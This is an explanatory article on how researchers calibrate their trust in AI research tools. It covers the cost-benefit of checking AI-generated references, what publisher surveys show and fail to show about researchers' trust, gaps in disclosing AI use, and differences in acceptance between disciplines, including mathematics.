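# How researchers judge when to trust AI research tools

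## What calibrated trust means for AI research tools

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a tool performs on each task. The idea comes from research on autopilots and factory control systems. It now matters to academics because they use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and summarise papers, draft text, analyse data, write code and prove theorems, and a tool can be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another. Trusting a tool too much can put errors into the published record, while trusting it too little wastes time on redoing correct work.

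In most of this research, trust means a person's belief that a tool will do a task correctly, and investigators usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance means acting on the tool's output, such as by pasting a reference into a manuscript or running a script on the real data. An observer can see reliance, and it can differ from stated trust. A doctoral student who rates a chatbot two out of five for trust may still use its summary before a deadline. Reliability is how often a given tool is correct on a given task.

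### Lee and See's model

The standard account of calibrated trust is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by two engineers, Lee and See. Its examples involve physical systems. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after the navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

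Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about the machine and leads to an intention to use it. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, but other factors can also affect it, such as workload, lack of time, the effort of setting up the machine, or the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, so two people with the same trust may behave quite differently.

The model centers on a graph that plots a person's trust on the vertical axis against the machine's capability on the horizontal axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it, where trust exceeds capability and people misuse the machine. What Lee and See called distrust lies below it, where people leave a capable machine unused. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" when the machine is a language model because the word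 emphasizes the opportunities that over-cautious users miss.

Calibrated trust is only useful if it is specific. Lee and See ask whether a person trusts a particular function or the whole system, and whether that trust keeps up with changes over time. Both kinds of specificity are hard to achieve with AI research tools. Someone who finds that a chatbot polishes English well can easily come to trust its account of the literature too. Companies also replace the model behind a product so often that an impression formed last spring may be of what is effectively a different tool.

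Trust and reliance also affect each other. People learn about a machine largely by relying on it, so a person who stops using one stops collecting evidence about it. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust often doesn't fully recover after a machine improves. People also monitor a machine less when they trust it highly, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. For example, a false reference doesn't reduce a user's trust if nobody looks it up. Ground-truth feedback, in which the user later learns whether the output was correct, breaks this cycle. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that without this feedback, people did not come to rely on good AI advisers more than on bad ones.

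### Knowing the average and knowing the case

Suppose a tool answers 100 factual questions and gets 60 right. Two researchers, Anna and Ben, know this record. Anna gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct. She is perfectly calibrated because her confidence matches the tool's accuracy over the whole set, but she can't tell which 40 answers are wrong. If she keeps 60 answers, she has to pick them at random and can expect 24 to be wrong. Ben also expects 60 right answers and keeps 60, but he knows the field well enough to recognise most of the wrong ones, so only six of the answers he keeps are wrong.

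Ben has resolution, the ability to tell a tool's correct outputs from its wrong ones, and Anna lacks it. (Lee and See used the word a little more broadly, for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability.) Anna's flat 60% comes from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), which applies it to the confidence scores that a language model attaches to its own answers. Those scores can also be well calibrated and still have poor resolution. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, a developer would have to withhold 52% of the correct answers as well. So a researcher cannot rely on the tool's own expressions of doubt to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

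Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the contrast in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when the two disagree. They leave out cases of agreement because those don't show whether the person followed the AI. Their benchmark is a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. A real person falls short of it partly by following the AI too often or too seldom. To isolate the rest of the shortfall, the researchers compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who must accept the same number of the AI's recommendations but picks the best ones. They call this remainder discrimination loss. Anna and Ben accept the same number of answers, so the whole gap between them is a difference in discrimination loss. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024)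 likewise separates a "calibration gap" from a "discrimination gap" in how people judge language models' answers.

Anna could have learned her 60% from a published benchmark. Ben's skill is harder to acquire because it requires knowing the subject or having some way to check.

### The tools and their errors

General chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in prose. They may search the web first or answer from memory, using only what they learned in training, in which case no document supports the answer. Retrieval-based literature tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Semantic Scholar search a collection of papers and answer from what they find. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to check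 every reference a chat model generates from memory, but only to spot-check details that a literature tool extracts from a paper in its index.

Research agents take a question, run a series of searches, read the results and write a report with citations. Coding agents write programs, run them, read the error messages and revise; researchers use them to clean data and run statistics. Proof checkers such as Lean are conventional software, not AI. They mechanically verify each step of a formal proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

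Some of the errors these tools make take much longer to find than others. Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, are among the quickest to find. They are also the best-known form of hallucination, the usual term for plausible AI output that is false or has no source. A fabricated reference may have a plausible title, real authors and a real journal, but a search for the title usually exposes it in a minute or two. It takes longer to catch a citation to a real paper that does not support the claim, because the paper will turn up in a search and someone has to open it and look for the relevant passage.

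Summaries can also overgeneralise from what a paper does say, as when a trial in 60 elderly men becomes "the drug lowers blood pressure". Gogovi describes a similar fault at the level of a whole field, where AI-written syntheses understate disagreements and give a false impression of consensus. In data analysis, code can run but compute the wrong thing. For example, a script that merges two tables may silently drop every participant with a missing value and then report an average for only those who remain. No error message appears, so the analyst has to read the code or try it on data where the answer is already known.

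Omissions are often the hardest errors to find, because there is nothing on the page to check. Specialists in literature searching measure them by recall, the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Precision is the share of the items found that are relevant. A reader can judge precision from the list of results, but judging recall requires an independent search, which may take as long as the tool was supposed to save. *The Checking Problem* (2026), written about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using, even if all its output is reviewed, when checking takes much less effort than doing the work, but not when checking takes nearly as much.

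### When a check is worth its cost

Researchers can quickly check whether a reference exists. Checking saves time on average when *pL* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the probability that the reference is false, *L* is the minutes a missed error wastes later, and *c* is the minutes a check takes. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes and a check takes two, the break-even probability is *c*/*L*, or about 3.3%. The check is worth making if 5% of references are false, because skipping it wastes three minutes on average, but not if 2% are false, because skipping it wastes only 1.2 minutes.

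Factories have an older version of this rule, which the American quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming set out in his book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises it, a firm should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of a defect further down the line, and otherwise inspect none. One television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The company showed undertrust by testing every circuit when only 0.015% were defective.

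But Deming's rule assumes a stable defect rate, and he wanted firms to keep inspecting enough parts to know that it was stable. Researchers have more reason to keep checking, because the rate of false references, *p*, may vary with the tool, the subject and the way of asking, and they can't learn *p* without checking. The rule also assumes that a check catches the error. If it catches only a share *d* of errors, checking is worthwhile when *dpL* exceeds *c*. When the error is a real paper that does not support the claim, *d* is roughly zero for a quick title search.

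If a paper has 40 references, and each independently has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that all are genuine is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45%. The list therefore has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false entry, even though checking any single entry looked like a waste of time.

Whether this changes the decision depends on how the damage adds up. If each false reference causes a separate loss of 60 minutes, the decision stays the same, because the author would spend 80 minutes checking everything to avoid an expected loss of 48. But an editor who finds one invented reference may reject the whole paper, and a second one then adds little damage. If a single false entry does all the damage, checking the full list is worthwhile once that damage exceeds about 144 minutes, which a rejection surely does. Checking half the list is not a sensible compromise. If the damage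 is 144 minutes, the author loses 80 minutes on average by checking either everything or nothing, and about 88 by checking half.

Treating false references as independent is a simplification. A tool that is weak in some area of the literature will probably produce them in clusters. If the average rate is still 2%, clustering makes a given list less likely to contain a false reference, but a list with one is more likely to contain others, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest.

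The author's 60 minutes also leave out the time lost by the reviewer who hunts for the missing paper and the later authors who copy the citation. If everyone's losses came to 300 minutes, the check would be worth doing even at 2%. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a similar gap between a worker's interests and an institution's. The worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result, weighing only his or her own gains and losses. In their numerical illustration, a failure harms the institution twice as much as the worker. Some workers in the model verify less than the institution would want, even though they are fully rational. A tiny difference in skill at spotting AI errors can also be enough to switch a worker from doing the task by hand to delegating it.

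### What would show that trust is calibrated

A trust rating can be judged calibrated or miscalibrated only by comparing it with the tool's capability. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that this relation between trust and capability changes as people gain experience. Many studies still ask for a single general rating. Good evidence would measure trust and reliability for the same tool, on the same task, in the same period. Comparing a 2026 survey in which chemists rate "AI" with a 2024 test of one chatbot's references meets none of these conditions.

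Reliance needs to be measured separately from trust ratings, because a person's rating may be unrelated to how they check a tool's output or what they accept. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, meaning that they could tell correct advice from incorrect and acted on the difference. A high rate of agreement with an accurate tool doesn't establish this, since it may be mere compliance. Most of the studies had participants answer, see the advice, then answer again, which lets investigators count both the wrong advice people took and the right advice they turned down. The studies are weaker evidence about academics, because 20 of them used novices and only two used people with expertise in the subject or in AI.

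This kind of evidence may not exist for some tasks. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that trust calibration presupposes a known correct answer, a stable benchmark and a problem whose terms are already fixed. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool for advice, takes the path it correctly identifies as shorter, and is hurt when a storm breaks because that path has no shelter. The hiker was right to trust the recommendation but had asked the wrong question. This objection is weaker for much of the work researchers give to AI, which has definite answers, such as whether a reference exists or whether a regression coefficient follows from the data and the stated model. It is much stronger when a doctoral student asks an AI tool which gap in the literature is worth three years of work. Nobody knows the answer, and the tool's summary of the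 field may shape the student's idea of what a good answer would look like.

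## What researchers say about AI in surveys

In the large surveys since 2025, most researchers say they use AI for some part of their work, but only about a fifth say they trust it. Academic journal publishers ran most of these surveys. Each publisher chose its own questions and recruited respondents differently, so their figures often can't be compared directly, even when they look similar.

### The main results

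The publisher Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 and announced the results in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Wiley found that 84% used AI for some aspect of their work, up from 57% in its 2024 survey. Use for research and publication tasks rose from 45% to 62%. More respondents also worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations (64%, up from 51%) and about privacy and security (58%, up from 47%). The share of tasks listed by Wiley in which researchers believed AI already outperformed humans fell from 53% to 30%.

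Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research* reports that 85% of 2,059 respondents said AI made them more efficient, and 73% said it improved the quality of their work. The number of respondents is close to the number of AI users in the sample, so these figures probably leave out people who don't use AI.

The publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,234 researchers in August and September 2025 (*Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers*, 2025). Among them, 22% called AI tools trustworthy and 39% called them unreliable, while 74% called peer-reviewed research trustworthy. The share who used AI for work rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. When asked what would increase their confidence in a tool, 59% chose automatic citation of references, the most popular answer. Citations make checking easier, but readers who gain confidence from them without opening the papers may overtrust the tool.

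In June 2026 the journal Nature polled its readers through its website, social media and an email newsletter, and reported the results in *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (2026). (FOMO is the fear of missing out.) Of the 1,907 scientists who answered, 63% said the risks of using tools such as language models to analyse data and literature outweigh the benefits. About 48% felt negative about AI overall and 30% felt positive. A quarter used AI tools in their research every day, and 34% never did. Nearly 60% thought they would fall behind if they didn't use AI.

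If 63% of respondents think the risks outweigh the benefits and 66% use AI at least monthly, then at least 29% of respondents, or 44% of the users, do both. Some of them may object to general chatbots and use only specialised scientific models, which tended to be more popular. Others seem to rely on tools they don't much trust. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral candidate in Brisbane, told Nature that he used a language model to extract data from articles because doing it by hand would have been so hard. The model made mistakes, and he said the quality of the work had not improved.

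Oxford University Press surveyed more than 2,600 researchers around the world and published the results in September 2026 in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*. Only 20% trusted AI-generated outputs and 26% found AI-generated literature summaries accurate, yet 64% said AI benefited their research. If the same people answered the questions about trust and benefit, at least 44% found AI beneficial without trusting its output. That is reasonable if they treat the output as a draft or a list of leads.

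In OUP's survey, 80% of respondents said they always cross-check AI outputs, and 83% said they had established practices for checking citations that AI generates. Both figures are probably too high, because a publisher was asking its potential authors whether they behave responsibly, and "always" allows no exceptions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied ChatGPT records from 1,819 scientists and found that the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of requests. This doesn't refute OUP's 80%, since scientists can check answers elsewhere, but it suggests treating the figure with caution.

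Ithaka S+R, a non-profit research group that studies higher education, surveyed 4,003 researchers at US institutions in late 2025. Its report, *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026), describes deep divisions over AI but broad agreement that researchers should disclose their use of it. Respondents also spread responsibility for governing AI across the whole scholarly system, which Ithaka S+R warns could leave gaps in accountability.

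SciPinion, a company that collects the opinions of scientific experts, has polled researchers about AI since 2023. Its latest poll, *AI in Scientific Practice* (2026), was the first to include a question on whether researchers' views come mainly from hands-on experience or from the wider discussion of AI. This distinction matters for interpreting all of these surveys, because researchers can have firm opinions about the references a chatbot provides without ever having requested any.

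### What counts as using AI

Wiley's 84% and Elsevier's 58% come from surveys run at about the same time, and most of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. Elsevier's full report, *Researcher of the Future* (2025), also contains a figure of 84%, but for people who had ever used an AI tool, whether or not for work. OUP asked, "How often do you use AI tools in your academic research?" Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) reports that the share answering "never" ranged from 15% to 35% across fields.

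| Survey | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wiley, August 2025 | Any aspect of work | 84% |
| Wiley, August 2025 | Research or publication tasks | 62% |
| *Researcher of the Future*, August to September 2025 | Ever used an AI tool | 84% |
| *Researcher of the Future*, August to September 2025 | Used AI for work | 58% |
| Nature, June 2026 | Uses AI tools in research at least monthly | 66% |
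| Research Agenda, on OUP's 2026 survey | Uses AI tools in academic research, even if rarely | 65% to 85%, by field |

Researchers' use of a tool is also weak evidence that they trust it. In Wiley's survey, 80% of researchers had used a general-purpose chatbot, but only 25% had tried a specialised research tool. The full report, *ExplanAItions 2025* (2025), concludes that researchers turn to ChatGPT and similar tools because they are the most accessible, not because they are the best for science. On average, only 11% had heard of each of the specialised tools Wiley asked about.

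### Does more use bring less trust?

Many people have read Wiley's figures as evidence that researchers trust AI less the more they use it. The Broken House Company blog post *Researchers' trust in AI declines despite increased adoption* (2026) suggests that researchers may be losing respect for AI as they become familiar with it. Wiley itself attributes researchers' increased caution to hands-on experience. Both explanations assume that the same people used AI more and came to think less of it.

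But Wiley compared different samples. Its 2024 study covered 4,946 researchers, according to infoDOCKET (2025), and the 45% figure for research use came from a first wave of only 1,043 of them. Chance alone can't explain the 13-percentage-point rise in worry, which would be about seven times its standard error even if the 51% in 2024 also came from that smaller group. But the standard error only accounts for random differences between samples from the same population. If Wiley reached a different mix of fields, countries or career stages in 2025, worry could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

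New users may also explain part of the rise in worry about hallucinations, but probably not all of it. Early adopters are probably keener on AI than later ones, so the average user may become more sceptical as adoption spreads. If the worry figures cover only users, and the 57 in every 100 researchers who used AI in 2024 kept their opinions, about 91% of the 27 newcomers would have to be worried to raise the average from 51% to 64%. If the figures cover all researchers, this effect disappears, because the newcomers were already counted before they started using AI.

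The share of tasks at which AI seemed better than humans fell from 53% to 30%, but this may exaggerate the change in opinion. Wiley seems to have calculated the 53% in 2024 by counting the tasks at which more than half of respondents thought AI outperformed humans, which was more than 20 of 43. If it calculated the 2025 figure in the same way, a task on which agreement slipped from 52% to 48% would no longer count, so small shifts in opinion on many borderline tasks could produce a large drop.

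Within a single year, however, groups with more access to AI or higher use of it tended to view it more favourably. Wiley's corporate researchers were more likely to have AI tools from their employer (58%, against 40% of all respondents), and they thought AI outperformed humans in 50% of the tasks. In Elsevier's survey, China had the highest share of researchers using AI for work, at 69%, and 60% of Chinese researchers thought AI could improve the quality of their work, compared with 22% in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom. OUP sorted its respondents into five types and found that the least trusting, the "persistent sceptics", were most often in the arts and humanities, where use was also lowest.

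People who already think well of a tool are more likely to start using it, so these comparisons don't establish that using AI creates trust. They do make it unlikely that experience generally puts researchers off. Worry could have risen among both users and non-users, for instance because of news about fabricated references, while users remained more optimistic. Separating these explanations would require asking the same researchers the same questions before and after they started using a particular tool.

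### Worry, distrust and the wording of questions

Trust in a tool depends on how likely the user thinks an error is, while worry also depends on how much damage the error would do. A researcher may believe that 98% of a chatbot's references are genuine and still worry about the damage a single false one could do. Worry can therefore rise without any loss of trust if people start using AI for more important work. Wiley's respondents may have done so, since far more of them used AI for research and publication in 2025 than in 2024.

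Some survey questions combine several concerns. PolicyViz (2026) describes a survey of public policy researchers in which 80% cited concerns about accuracy, reliability or usefulness as a barrier to using AI more. That 80% would include both an economist who thinks a chatbot is accurate but not useful for her work and a colleague who has caught it inventing data.

The word "trust" can also refer to different things. In OUP's 2024 survey, only 8% of researchers trusted AI companies not to use their research data without permission, as Times Higher Education's *'Use of AI in research widespread but distrust still high'* (2024) reports. Comparing this figure with the 20% who trusted AI outputs in 2026 doesn't show that trust rose, because the first question was about the conduct of companies and the second was about the quality of their tools' output.

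The answer options in a survey also affect its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of the American public and finds that many people choose a middle option when there is one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37% chose the middle option, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the share of positive views depended heavily on the format.

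In Elsevier's results, too, many researchers may have called AI tools neither trustworthy nor unreliable. Evans (2026), in *Researchers have their say on what research integrity means*, an article for Elsevier, emphasises that only 22% of researchers call the tools trustworthy. If respondents chose from a single scale, 39% called them unreliable and another 39% gave neither answer. Declining to choose may even be the most sensible response to a question about AI tools in general, given how much they differ.

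### Who answers and who asks

Respondents to Nature's poll chose to take part, and people who are angry or excited about AI are more likely to do so than people who find it mildly useful. The 63% figure describes only the 1,907 people who answered, 38% of them in the United States, and adding a margin of error would not make it a valid estimate for scientists as a whole.

In *The US Researcher Survey 2025 Is Open* (2025), Ithaka S+R reports inviting more than 200,000 people from a list. It received 4,003 responses, a response rate of about 2%. A random sample of 4,003 people would have a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, but a low response rate can cause much larger errors. If 30% of the people invited were hostile to AI and were twice as likely as everyone else to reply, they would make up 46% of the respondents. This is probably less of a problem for Ithaka S+R than for Nature,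 because Ithaka S+R's survey also covered funding, academic freedom and research integrity, which gave people other reasons to take part.

Surveys by AI companies have a bias in the opposite direction. Liao and colleagues, all three of whom are OpenAI staff or contractors, surveyed scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers and report that 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the figure comes from 250 people who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. In Nature's poll, only 23% thought AI tools were having a positive impact on research. The questions differ, since a scientist can expect faster discoveries and still think AI is harming science, but how each organisation found its respondents probably explains a good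 part of the gap.

Google's figures are also more favourable than Nature's. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) reported that nearly half of more than 600 scientists said they used some form of AI every day, about twice the share in Nature's poll. Even so, the researchers reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI output.

Publishers have commercial interests in AI. Wiley supplies scholarly content to AI developers, and *ExplanAItions 2025* recommends building such content into the general-purpose tools that researchers already use. Elsevier sells AI research tools, and one of its presidents said when announcing the survey that researchers "need solutions they can trust". Oxford University Press' *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (2026) describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, that connects universities' AI systems to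 OUP's publications. Nature belongs to Springer Nature, which also develops AI tools for researchers.

A publisher's commercial interests affect which questions its survey asks and which answers it offers, though this doesn't mean that the numbers are false. Elsevier owns a large stock of peer-reviewed papers, so it benefits from a finding that researchers distrust today's AI but would have more confidence in tools trained on such papers. Two of the five features that Elsevier reports as raising confidence concern access to scholarly literature. These are up-to-date sources and high-quality peer-reviewed content, each at 55%. None of the five is an independent test of how often the tool is right. The closest is regular review of its outputs by human experts, at 49%.

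### Disclosure of AI use

Researchers broadly agree that they should disclose AI use, but many don't know what that requires. In OUP's survey, 74% were unsure what to disclose, and 44% feared that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Only 36% kept records of how they used AI. One respondent, unsure of the rules, said they tried to make their AI use undetectable. In a survey of public policy researchers described by PolicyViz, 91% wanted clearer standards.

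Many researchers admit that they don't fully disclose their use of AI. Nearly half of the journal authors in OUP's survey did not acknowledge the full extent of their use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'not fully disclosing' AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report on a 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers by Springer Nature and the consultancy TBI Communications. In that survey, 69% used AI frequently or occasionally, and a third had never disclosed it.

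Journals don't always ask researchers to declare whether they used AI. OUP surveyed 1,119 people who had published an article in the previous year, and Research Agenda reports that 42% said the journal had asked them, 40% said it had not, and 18% weren't sure. Among 789 recent book authors, 52% said nobody had asked them, as did 61% of 535 grant applicants.

Disclosure is much rarer in published papers than these surveys might suggest. Researchers at Peking University analysed more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter. That percentage includes papers written without AI, but even among those the team suspected of containing AI-assisted writing, only one in 40 disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare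 AI* (2026). Some of those suspicions are surely wrong, but if half were wrong and every disclosure was genuine, the rate would still be only one in 20.

The Peking team suggests that fear of stigma keeps disclosure low. The Scientist reports that the team also found that disclosure was increasing, and took this as a sign that journals' policies were helping.

This reluctance may also lead surveys to underestimate reliance on AI, since people who hide their AI use from editors may understate it in a publisher's questionnaire, even an anonymous one.

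Researchers who don't record which passages or references came from a chatbot also can't work out later how often it was wrong. OUP's new guidelines ask authors to disclose any significant use of AI and to verify what it generates. Disclosure would help readers most if authors also described their checks, such as whether anyone opened the papers in a bibliography that AI helped to compile.

### Why these surveys cannot show calibration

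When Wiley published its 2025 results, its executive Jay Flynn said that greater use had led researchers to "recalibrate expectations dramatically". Wiley tested no AI tools, so its figures don't show whether those expectations became more accurate. Researchers may have corrected their earlier overtrust, or they may have started to undertrust the tools as the tools improved. Both the Wiley and Elsevier surveys date from the summer of 2025, before the release of the models that researchers use today.

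The share of people who trust a tool also doesn't measure how much they trust it. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of references right and every researcher knows this. If 20% of them are willing to call a tool trustworthy at that level and the rest insist on 99%, a survey will find that only 20% trust it, even though everyone's belief about the chatbot is exactly right. In another population, half might expect it to be right every time and half 80% of the time. Their average belief would again be 90%, although nobody's belief was correct.

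The surveys also ask about AI in general, and because so few respondents know the specialised tools, many are probably thinking of ChatGPT. Even a question about one named tool may be too broad, because a tool can be more reliable for some uses than for others. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome, its model for predicting the effects of genetic mutations, only on human and mouse data, and it performs less well on other species. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that she knows colleagues who use it on other species anyway.

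A better survey would ask respondents to estimate how well a specific tool does a specific task, such as how many of 100 references from a named chatbot, in their own field, would be genuine. Investigators could then generate 100 references with the same version of the chatbot and count the genuine ones. This would show whether researchers' expectations match the tool's average performance. To test whether researchers can recognise the false references, investigators would have to show them the list.

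## How acceptance differs between disciplines

Researchers in the humanities, mathematics and qualitative social science tend to be more reluctant to use AI than those in the physical and technical sciences. Some refuse a tool because it makes mistakes, which is a judgement about its reliability. Others would refuse it even if it never made any, for example because they think doctoral students should learn to write proofs themselves. Low use of AI in a field therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its researchers undertrust it.

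### Surveys that compare fields

Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues surveyed researchers at two large German organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, and received 6,215 complete responses in June 2024 (*Who uses AI in research, and for what?*, 2026). About a quarter of the researchers used AI tools at least daily and 22% never did (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, 2025).

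Interviewed for *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision* (Fisch, 2026), Chugunova divided the researchers by type of work into line managers, analysts and "doers", who carry out manual and technical tasks. The doers were the most sceptical, which didn't surprise her because AI offers them little. A researcher who spends the day aligning lasers, for example, might have no use for a chatbot even if they trusted its answers.

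The German team also tested how well respondents could use a language model. They showed each person a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked for a prompt that would get the model to identify it. A prompt passed if at least one of ten attempts gave the right answer or suggested uploading the picture. Only 21% of researchers wrote a prompt that passed, and people with training did much better. Differences in training could therefore give two fields quite different experiences of the same model. Among the public policy researchers described by PolicyViz, 80% had taught themselves to use AI tools and only 16% had received training from a university or employer.

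Publishers' surveys compare disciplines more directly. Briefly reports that in Wiley's 2025 survey, physical scientists were among the most likely to use AI and to adopt it early, while researchers in the humanities, mathematics and statistics were slower to adopt it. Trivedi and colleagues found that mathematicians were more likely than researchers in other fields to say they did not plan to use AI, although only a small minority of all respondents said so. That survey took place in 2025, before AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

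Trivedi and colleagues also found that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were keener on AI-assisted publishing than those in many fields of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is compatible with low use in research, since a historian who would never let a chatbot interpret a source may still welcome its help with an English abstract. But Springer Nature reported the finding while introducing a journal for AI-augmented research, so it had a reason to emphasise enthusiasm.

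Some of the difference between disciplines may come from how experienced their researchers are. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) describes a survey of 10,480 researchers. About 48% of those with less than three years' experience often used AI to gather information and edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. A discipline with many senior researchers would therefore look more sceptical even if its subject matter made no difference.

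*Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles* (Yang, Öge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 staff at one British university about what kept them from using AI in their teaching or other work. Each person chose three barriers from a list of 11. Academics outside STEM mostly reported ethical and cultural barriers, especially concerns about academic integrity. STEM staff put more emphasis on institutional ones, such as missing guidance or poor access to tools.

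The 11 options that Yang and colleagues gave staff didn't include AI giving wrong answers. The closest was uncertainty about whether AI improves learning outcomes, which they classed as an individual barrier, along with lack of time. A historian who avoided chatbots because they invent sources would have had to choose a different reason. The results therefore can't show that non-STEM academics care more about ethics than about errors. They are also limited because the staff volunteered to take part and many of the options concerned teaching.

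### Three possible explanations

Researchers may accept AI more readily where they can easily check its output. A programmer can test a script on data with a known answer, but a literary scholar has to read a novel to check an AI's interpretation of it. If ease of checking were the main reason disciplines differ, mathematicians and programmers would be among the keenest users and interpretive researchers among the most reluctant.

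Another possibility is that AI threatens some disciplines more directly because writing and interpreting are the research itself. A chemist who asks a chatbot to draft a paper has already done the experiment, while a philosopher who does the same may have delegated most of the research. If so, researchers should resist AI wherever the written argument is the main result, including in theoretical subjects where checking is easy.

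Fields also differ in how they give credit and train newcomers. If a discipline judges young researchers by the problems they solve on their own, a tool that solves those problems makes it harder to tell which researchers are good. Resistance to the tool for this reason could grow as the tool improves.

### Mathematics

Proof checkers such as Lean give mathematicians an unusually good way to check results, but *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a verified proof may still not address the intended problem.

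For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The MIT researchers distributed the questionnaire through departmental mailing lists, word of mouth and group chats, and they warn that the survey was informal and not rigorous data collection. Almost all the responses came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released AI solutions to more than 700 open problems.

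The respondents gave sharply different accounts of how reliable AI is. One thought it was probably at least as helpful as their adviser, while another called it "deeply incompetent at original research". Someone else had spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and an AI immediately found a much shorter one. But when another respondent tested a model on a small lemma, it correctly identified the lemma as true, failed to provide the promised citations and then gave a faulty proof. Another had received wrong definitions and invented programming syntax, and often found that checking the answers took longer than consulting books and colleagues.

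Most of these accounts could be accurate, since the respondents used different models on different problems. Of those with access to a subscription, 62% paid for it themselves, and a student on a cheap plan may see much weaker results than the ones AI companies announce. But the general claim that AI is incompetent at original research was already wrong, and anyone who still expected it to fail at all original mathematics was undertrusting it. As Brandenberger and colleagues note, a language model had settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September.

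It is not known how common such undertrust is. The respondent who called AI incompetent also complained that the questionnaire never asked how competent respondents thought AI was. The accounts of reliability come from free-text answers. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the answers they had permission to quote.

Many of the other objections would apply even to a perfect tool. One doctoral student avoided AI because they believed handing over their thinking at this stage would damage their ability to solve problems later. Another respondent considered AI too unethical to use "regardless of its genuine usefulness". A third trusted an AI proof completely but objected to what they had failed to learn from it. They compared the proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which they could cross knowing that every plank was solid, but without ever touching the rock of the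 valley below.

Better AI makes some of these problems worse. Several respondents had become reluctant to share unfinished work in case someone used AI to complete it first. In one case, a research group had committed to solving a problem with little help from AI and described its progress to a visiting student, who later sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had written papers that were essentially write-ups of AI-discovered proofs. They thought the papers were good for their CV but weren't proud of them. In the survey, 69.9% of respondents said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. That question didn't mention AI, but almost all of the rest of the questionnaire was about it.

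Some respondents used AI although they didn't accept it. One would have preferred never to use it but felt unable to compete without it, and another had an adviser who expected students to use it heavily. A third was keen to use AI openly with collaborators but was ashamed to, and used it only in private.

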